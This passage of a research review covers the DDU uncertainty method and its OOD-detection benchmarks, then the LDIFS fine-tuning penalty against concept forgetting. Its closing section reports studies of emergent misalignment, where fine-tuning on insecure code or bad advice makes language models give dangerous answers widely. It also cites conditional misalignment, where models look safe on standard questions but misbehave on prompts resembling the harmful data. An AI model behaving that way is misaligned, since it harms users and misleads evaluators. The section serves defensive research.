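The third is the Mahalanobis method of Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018). Like DDU, it fits Gaussians to a trained network's features, but it uses one covariance for all classes instead of one per class, and it puts no constraint on the features. Its best results relied on perturbing the inputs, combining several layers and tuning on OOD examples. DDU uses none of these steps. In Mukhoti and colleagues' ablation, the shared covariance did better only when the unfamiliar images came from SVHN.

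### Results on standard benchmarks

The table shows AUROC for Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. The ensemble has five members and uses the entropy of their averaged prediction.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.44% | 89.39% | 88.42% |
| DUQ | 93.71% | 85.92% | 86.83% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.13% | 89.97% |
| DDU | 97.86% | 91.34% | 91.07% |
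| Ensemble | 97.73% | 92.13% | 90.06% |

DDU and the ensemble are effectively tied on SVHN, since the difference is smaller than the reported error margins. The ensemble was a slightly more accurate classifier, at 96.59% against DDU's 95.97%. DDU's advantage over softmax entropy depends on the network. With a ResNet-50, DDU reached 94.77% on SVHN and softmax entropy reached 93.80%.

ImageNet-O is a harder test, because its creators selected images that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassifies. With that network, softmax entropy scored 51.42%, close to guessing, while DDU scored 71.29% and a three-network ensemble scored 62.43%. These figures come from the 2023 conference version, whereas the 2022 preprint reported only 59.44% for DDU. The networks' accuracy and ECE are identical in both versions, so the improvement probably comes from a change in how the researchers scored detection.

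### Choosing what to label

Mukhoti and colleagues used active learning to test whether DDU can tell the two uncertainties apart. In active learning, a network repeatedly picks the unlabelled images it is most uncertain about, receives their labels and trains again. For this test they created Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with ambiguous ones. They made each ambiguous digit by blending the internal codes of two real digits in a generative model and decoding the result. To remove meaningless images, they discarded those on which an ensemble's predictions disagreed too much.

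On ordinary digits, DDU needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 245 for softmax entropy and 155 for an ensemble that selected images by mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues then used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits and peaked at 50%. The ensemble using mutual information also did well.

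The set-up strongly favours methods that avoid ambiguity. The accuracy test used only ordinary digits, so labels for ambiguous ones were of little use. The filter also removed the ambiguous digits that mutual information would have been most likely to select. Few real datasets are 98% ambiguous.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues found the opposite pattern on less artificial data in *probly* (2026), a software library and benchmark covering many uncertainty methods. Choosing examples to label by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing them by epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10, and consistently better on two tabular datasets. They suggest that this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are useful. DDU's result therefore applies to data in which ambiguous examples are both very common and uninformative.

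### Labelling every pixel

For semantic segmentation, DDU treats each pixel as a separate example. Mukhoti and colleagues first checked whether each position in the image needed its own Gaussians. Pixels of the same class had similar features wherever they were, so one Gaussian per class was enough.

On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, a forward pass took 264 milliseconds with DDU, 876 with a three-network ensemble and 1,577 with five passes of MC dropout. DDU also scored highest on the three patch measures that Mukhoti and Gal proposed in 2018. In one photograph, the density was low across a large region that the network mislabelled, while softmax entropy was high only along the edges of objects. The evaluation images came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment didn't test distribution shift.

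### Generating harder tests

Mukhoti's next paper on the subject, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticises the dataset pairs on which DDU had done well. The pairing of CIFAR-10 with SVHN is fairly arbitrary, and vision transformers (a newer type of image network) had already passed 99.5% on it. The paper proposes generating test images from the training set instead. These include "near OOD" images, which look like the training images but belong to none of the classes, and "shifted" images, which look different but keep their class.

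Both kinds of image come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Mukhoti and his co-authors added two terms to the generator's objective: a measure of how different two images look, and the mutual information of an ensemble, which serves as a proxy for unfamiliar content. The generator keeps the visual difference small and the mutual information high for near OOD images, and does the reverse for shifted images.

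The near OOD images were harder to detect. ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, had an AUROC of 84.70% on them, down from 91.36% on ImageNet-O, and three related models lost between 8 and 9 points. ViT-L/16's ECE rose to 22.8% on the shifted images, compared with 2.4% on ordinary ImageNet images and 15.0% on sketches. Part of that rise comes from selecting images with low mutual information, which favours images on which networks agree confidently, even when they are wrong.

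The paper's boldest suggestion is that researchers may not need an outside OOD dataset. Its main evidence is that models rank in broadly the same order on the generated images as on conventional benchmarks. The four transformers rank in exactly the same order on ImageNet-O and the near OOD images, but they are closely related. The argument also assumes that conventional benchmarks reflect real-world performance, which the paper says is not guaranteed. Agreement with the benchmarks proves little if they don't reflect it, and if they do, the new images mainly make the test harder without changing which model performs best.

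A training experiment gives better support. A ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100 to be uncertain about a set of outliers, then tested on Tiny-ImageNet, which it had not seen. AUROC was 79.5% with no outliers, 83.1% with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and 84.4% with the generated images. Training with the generated images therefore carried over to real ones, even though many of the generated images are unrecognisable jumbles of patches.

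A different generated test suggests that detector rankings are not stable. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for the variations of SVHN images that each detector scored as most familiar. Six detectors had an AUROC above 99% on the original images. On GAN-made variations, their AUROCs ranged from 16.9% for the Mahalanobis method to 89.3% for the best, with SNGP at 48.8%. The search looked for each detector's worst failures, so these figures don't estimate everyday performance, but they show that detectors with near-identical scores on a standard dataset pair can still differ greatly. Yoon and colleagues did not test DDU, but it uses Gaussians like the Mahalanobis method and spectral normalisation like SNGP.

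### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A self-driving car will often meet images that are somewhat unusual but that it can still classify, and the user needs to know which of those predictions are likely to be wrong. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) measured how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones on images with noise, blur and other corruptions, although they call this calibration. The table gives the AUROC for that task.

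| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving, changing light and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| DDU | 67.3% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

DDU came last or next to last on all three datasets, and on simulated driving its density was slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information that is irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. For example, rain changes the features of every pixel, including those the network still labels correctly.

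In DDU's defence, the study scored only its density, while DDU relies on softmax entropy to judge familiar images. But DDU tells users to ignore the softmax output when density is low, so that output offers little help with images that are unusual but still classifiable. The study also undermines the case for the distance constraint, because stronger constraints did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates. The authors suspect that distances between pixels mean little for images.

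### Do the two uncertainties separate in practice?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet. It first examined formulas, such as the ensemble formula, that split one model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Across twelve methods, the two estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.78, so they carried nearly the same information. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the paper attributes a correlation of no more than 0.45 to this effect.

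This result supports DDU's design, which takes its two estimates from different sources. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend using separate sources and cite DDU as a similar approach. Their own example pairs Mahalanobis distance with softmax entropy, which have a correlation of only 0.15.

DDU's density nevertheless did worst at detecting mildly corrupted images, with an AUROC of 67.5%. The Mahalanobis method did best, partly because it had been tuned on the same corruptions, but its lead disappeared on more severe ones. All methods started from the same pretrained network, which may have disadvantaged DDU because its constraint is meant to shape the features throughout training. The benchmark is also a reason for caution about DDU's original results, since on nine of thirteen tasks the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had little in common with their ranking on ImageNet.

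### Is density the right thing to measure?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that no adjustment can fix detectors of this kind. They say a detector should determine whether an image is more likely to come from some other distribution than from the training distribution, but density measures only how common the image's features are under the training distribution.

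They illustrate the difference with familiar data centred on 0 and unfamiliar data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each point by its true density under the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives larger values lower density and reaches 92%. It scores higher only because the unfamiliar data happen to lie on the right, and would fail badly if they lay on the left. The example shows that a better density model need not be a better detector, but it doesn't provide a usable alternative when nobody knows what the unfamiliar data will look like.

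Li and colleagues' experiments on images are more damaging to methods like DDU. They fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, much as DDU does, then deliberately made the covariances less accurate. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Spectral normalisation aims to prevent this kind of collapse, but it preserves pixel differences between images in general, not specifically those that separate dogs from cats.

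Larger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs to estimate the best score any feature-based detector could reach. Even for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the estimate was more than 5 points below a perfect score on a difficult ImageNet test. They also found that pretraining on many classes generally helps, because it leads a network to learn more distinctions.

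### Later use

The conference selected Mukhoti and colleagues' paper as a highlight in 2023, and benchmark studies have since used DDU as a standard baseline. Work on language models has also used other methods, including semantic entropy and spectral entropy, which are both available in Hofman and colleagues' *probly* library. These methods generate several responses to the same prompt and measure how much their meanings differ, which requires the kind of repeated computation that DDU was designed to avoid.

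## Fine-tuning a pretrained model without losing what it knows

Pretraining on broad data teaches a model many distinctions, but fine-tuning it on a narrower task can remove some of them. In a 2023 paper, Mukhoti and colleagues measured this loss in image models and proposed LDIFS, a penalty on changes to a model's features. LDIFS nearly eliminated this loss on average across the datasets they tested. In a later test on language models, it did almost nothing to stop fine-tuning from causing harmful behaviour.

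### CLIP and concept forgetting

Most of the experiments use CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network that encodes images and another that encodes text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images from the internet to produce similar encodings for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar encodings for mismatched pairs. CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes the names of the possible classes and picks the one whose encoding is closest to the image's.

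CLIP's features are poor for some tasks. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen features, reaches only 65.5% accuracy on SVHN's house numbers. Fine-tuning the whole image encoder raises this to 97.3%, while three methods that leave the encoder unchanged reach at most 69.8%.

Mukhoti and colleagues asked what happens to everything else the model could recognise. They call the loss of this ability concept forgetting, and they measure it by training a linear probe on some other dataset *D* before and after fine-tuning:

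$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(D) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(D) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{pretrained}}(D)$$

A negative value indicates forgetting. For example, standard fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the linear probe's accuracy on Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 types of car, from 80.8% to 75.1%.

Zero-shot accuracy on the same cars fell by 46.1 points. Standard fine-tuning changes the image encoder but not the text encoder, so the two can stop matching even if the image features still separate the classes. In that case, zero-shot accuracy would exaggerate how much the image encoder has forgotten. But someone who uses CLIP by typing in class names would still see the full drop in accuracy on these cars.

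Concept forgetting closely resembles catastrophic forgetting, the long-known tendency of networks to lose an old task when they learn a new one, and Mukhoti and colleagues claim little conceptual novelty. The two differ mainly in how researchers measure them. To measure catastrophic forgetting, researchers could retest a network on the labelled dataset it had first learned. But CLIP learned from captions rather than a fixed list of classes, and the pretraining data of such models are often inaccessible, so researchers can only test a sample of the concepts it learned.

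### Penalising changes in features

An older method called L2SP tries to limit forgetting by keeping the image encoder's weights θ close to their pretrained values θ₀. It adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{L2SP}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

Distance between weights is an imperfect guide to what a network does. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output, while a small change to an influential weight can alter many features. LDIFS, short for "ℓ₂ distance in feature space", instead penalises changes in the features Φ of the *N* training images:

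$$L_{\text{LDIFS}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\Phi_{\theta}(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

LDIFS takes the features from five points spread through the network, scales those from each point to length one, and joins them into a single list, which has 192,000 numbers for the main CLIP model. If the features at one point have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the originals, that point contributes 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1 to the squared distance. With λ = 10, the value used throughout the paper, this adds 1 to the loss. For comparison, cross-entropy is 0.69 when the correct class has a probability of 50%.

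When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a model on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it forgot more if they penalised only the last layer instead of several, and the features in its earlier layers drifted. Penalising several layers also kept the features of ordinary photographs and traffic signs close to their pretrained values, even though the researchers computed the penalty only on satellite images.

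### Results on ten tasks

Mukhoti and colleagues compared LDIFS with six existing methods on ten image-classification tasks. Two are standard fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy, and two add L2SP, with one version in each pair starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and the other from a linear probe. The last two are versions of FLYP, which also trains the text encoder. The table shows the average change in linear-probe accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points, and the accuracy on the new task. In the table, standard fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot classifier, while L2SP and LDIFS start from a linear probe, which generally worked better for them.

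| New task | Change elsewhere, standard | Change elsewhere, L2SP | Change elsewhere, LDIFS | New task, standard | New task, L2SP | New task, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | −11.12 | −2.11 | −0.29 | 97.30% | 96.54% | 96.95% |
| EuroSAT | −5.72 | −0.85 | +1.32 | 98.76% | 98.20% | 98.22% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | −5.90 | +1.18 | +1.27 | 98.52% | 95.00% | 97.81% |
| Stanford Cars | −1.56 | +0.47 | −0.18 | 83.48% | 83.87% | 85.26% |
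| CIFAR-100 | −0.96 | +1.03 | +0.86 | 88.60% | 86.94% | 88.99% |
| Mean of all ten | −4.37 | +0.29 | +0.86 | 91.90% | 90.69% | 91.66% |

On SVHN, LDIFS prevented nearly all the forgetting but lowered performance on the task itself by 0.35 points. It led to the least forgetting on eight of the ten tasks, while L2SP did better on Stanford Cars and CIFAR-100. L2SP comes closer to LDIFS than standard fine-tuning does, since it also avoids forgetting on average when it starts from a linear probe. LDIFS does better than L2SP by about 0.6 points on other datasets and 1 point on the new task.

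The averages also hide some losses. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with LDIFS, accuracy on other datasets rose by 1.18 points on average but fell by 1.31 points on Stanford Cars. More than half the net gain came from SVHN, where CLIP's original features were poor. LDIFS also protected zero-shot accuracy, which fell by only 4.0 points on Stanford Cars instead of 46.1.

### Other models and sequences of tasks

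Mukhoti and colleagues then used ImageNet to fine-tune nine models, including four versions of CLIP and several pretrained on images alone. LDIFS caused the least forgetting in all nine. With LDIFS, the average change on five other datasets ranged from −0.94 to +0.22 points, compared with −5.10 to −1.92 for standard fine-tuning. Within each family, larger models forgot less.

A model in use may need several updates, so Mukhoti and his co-authors also fine-tuned CLIP on three sequences of three tasks. Each sequence began with SVHN and ended with RESISC45, a set of aerial scenes. The middle task was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Stanford Cars. In all three sequences, LDIFS caused the least forgetting of earlier tasks among the fine-tuning methods. After the sequence with CIFAR-10, accuracy on SVHN was 96.7% with LDIFS, 91.9% with L2SP and 90.3% with standard fine-tuning. The best of five established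 methods for learning tasks in sequence reached 93.3%.

Retraining at each step on all the data seen so far kept SVHN accuracy slightly higher, at 97.0%. But it lowered accuracy on six datasets outside the sequence by 4.7 points, whereas LDIFS raised it by 0.1. Keeping old training data therefore preserves accuracy on the tasks it covers, but not the model's wider knowledge.

### What the experiments leave untested

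Linear probes test a model only on chosen datasets, so a model could forget something that none of them covers without changing the measure. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to define what a "concept" is. They also warn that LDIFS may preserve a pretrained model's biases along with its knowledge.

The paper does not measure calibration or OOD detection after fine-tuning. Preserved features might help a feature-based detector like DDU, from Mukhoti's earlier work, but the experiments don't test this. The paper cites Guande He and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that preserving pretrained features helps calibrate fine-tuned language models.

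### Later methods for image models

LDIFS penalises any movement of an image's features, even movement that loses no information. For example, rotating all the features together would incur a large penalty, even though a linear probe could still separate the classes just as well. In *Proxy-FDA*, Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) therefore try to preserve which images have similar features. Their method finds each image's nearest neighbours among the pretrained features of a training batch. During fine-tuning, it pulls those neighbours together and pushes other images away, whatever their labels. A small extra network generates synthetic features, called proxies, to make the batch more varied.

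On the same ten tasks, Proxy-FDA raised accuracy on other tasks by an average of 1.54 points, compared with 0.86 for LDIFS, and turned the small loss after fine-tuning on SVHN into a gain of 0.92 points. The average gain was still 1.39 points without the proxies, so most of the improvement came from preserving neighbours. Proxy-FDA increased fine-tuning time by 17%.

Huang and colleagues also found that Proxy-FDA moved features further than LDIFS did but forgot less. This weakens the idea that distance in feature space is the best guide to forgetting. A measure that compares the structure of whole sets of features tracked forgetting better. But comparing Proxy-FDA with LDIFS may not isolate the effect of the new penalty, because Proxy-FDA also builds its training batches from easily confused classes. The LDIFS figures are identical to those in the original paper, so LDIFS probably wasn't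 rerun with the same batches.

In a second study, *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether the fine-tuning images are enough to preserve what a model knows. They fine-tuned SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to find pictures of the same product, and penalised changes in the last layer's features on either the product pictures or generic ImageNet pictures. The table shows a product retrieval score out of 100 and the changes in average scores for retrieving other images and for matching images with text.

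| Method | Product retrieval | Change on other images | Change on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 76.9 | −6.0 | −12.8 |
| L2SP | 74.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| Feature penalty on product images | 69.5 | −1.4 | −2.7 |
| Feature penalty on ImageNet | 75.9 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| L2SP and feature penalty on ImageNet | 75.8 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

With product images, the penalty discourages the changes the new task requires, which may explain the low product score. Generic images avoid much of this conflict. The test used only the last layer, which Mukhoti and colleagues had already found inadequate, so it is somewhat unfair to LDIFS. ImageNet also contributes to the score for other images, although the improvement in matching text doesn't depend on that.

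Ypsilantis and colleagues make a more general criticism of how to choose λ. Mukhoti and colleagues chose it by accuracy on the new task, which does not directly measure how much other knowledge the model keeps. In the product experiments, that rule would have set λ to zero, removing the penalty. The alternative is to validate on both the new task and generic data.

### Language models and harmful behaviour

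Penalties on features can also reduce forgetting in language models. *PRISM* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a question-answering dataset with a penalty on changes in the shape of the features. The forgetting score was 0.680, compared with 0.763 for L2SP and 0.815 with no penalty. The model also learned the new task slightly better, but most of the forgetting remained.

For AI safety, the concern is whether fine-tuning removes safe behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model that learns to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice. One partial explanation is that the model forgets its earlier safety training. If so, a method that reduces forgetting might help.

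*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests LDIFS as one such defense and cites the original paper. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice. They applied the LDIFS penalty to every fifth layer. Another language model judged the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions and to questions like those in training.

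A good defence should prevent the general misalignment without blocking the narrow task, even if that task is harmful. Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether each defence lets a model learn something harmless but unusual, such as arithmetic in which plus and times swap meanings. The misalignment results in the table are averages over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, narrow task | Swapped arithmetic, accuracy |
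|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
| Penalty on changes in output probabilities | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Selected safety data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

LDIFS had almost no effect. Persona vectors worked far better. This method adds an "evil" direction to the model's features during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Mixing in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than aligned models do, also worked far better than LDIFS. Kaczér and colleagues judge this last method the best overall. These results come from single training runs.

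LDIFS failed as tested, but perhaps only because the penalty was too weak. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 changed little, and the model still learned both the harmful task and the swapped arithmetic about as well as with no defence. Kaczér and colleagues did not try values above 1. The penalty on output probabilities, at its lowest setting, also reduced misalignment on legal advice only from 25.3% to 23.5%, but a tenfold increase brought it below 3%. The choice of data alone cannot explain why LDIFS failed, because the penalty on output probabilities worked with the same fine-tuning examples.

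A low misalignment score doesn't prove that a model is safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that some common remedies, including further training on harmless data, leave models that behave well on standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

Other researchers protect only the features most closely linked to safety. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) limit changes along the direction in feature space that controls whether a model refuses a request. They report that drift in this direction is one cause of lost safety and that an appropriate constraint reduces it.

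Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content. The share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Yet linear probes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, so the models had lost almost nothing by the measure used for concept forgetting.

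Their remedy penalises squared movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying, in selected layers. The model remains free to change in other ways, and most of the change from learning to reason lies outside that direction. Zhu and colleagues report that the penalty restored safety in both models and preserved their reasoning. In some cases, the unwanted movement shifted to unprotected layers, so they had to extend the penalty. The original problem did not appear in the larger Qwen2.5 model or the two models from other families that they tested, so the evidence for the remedy comes from only two related models.
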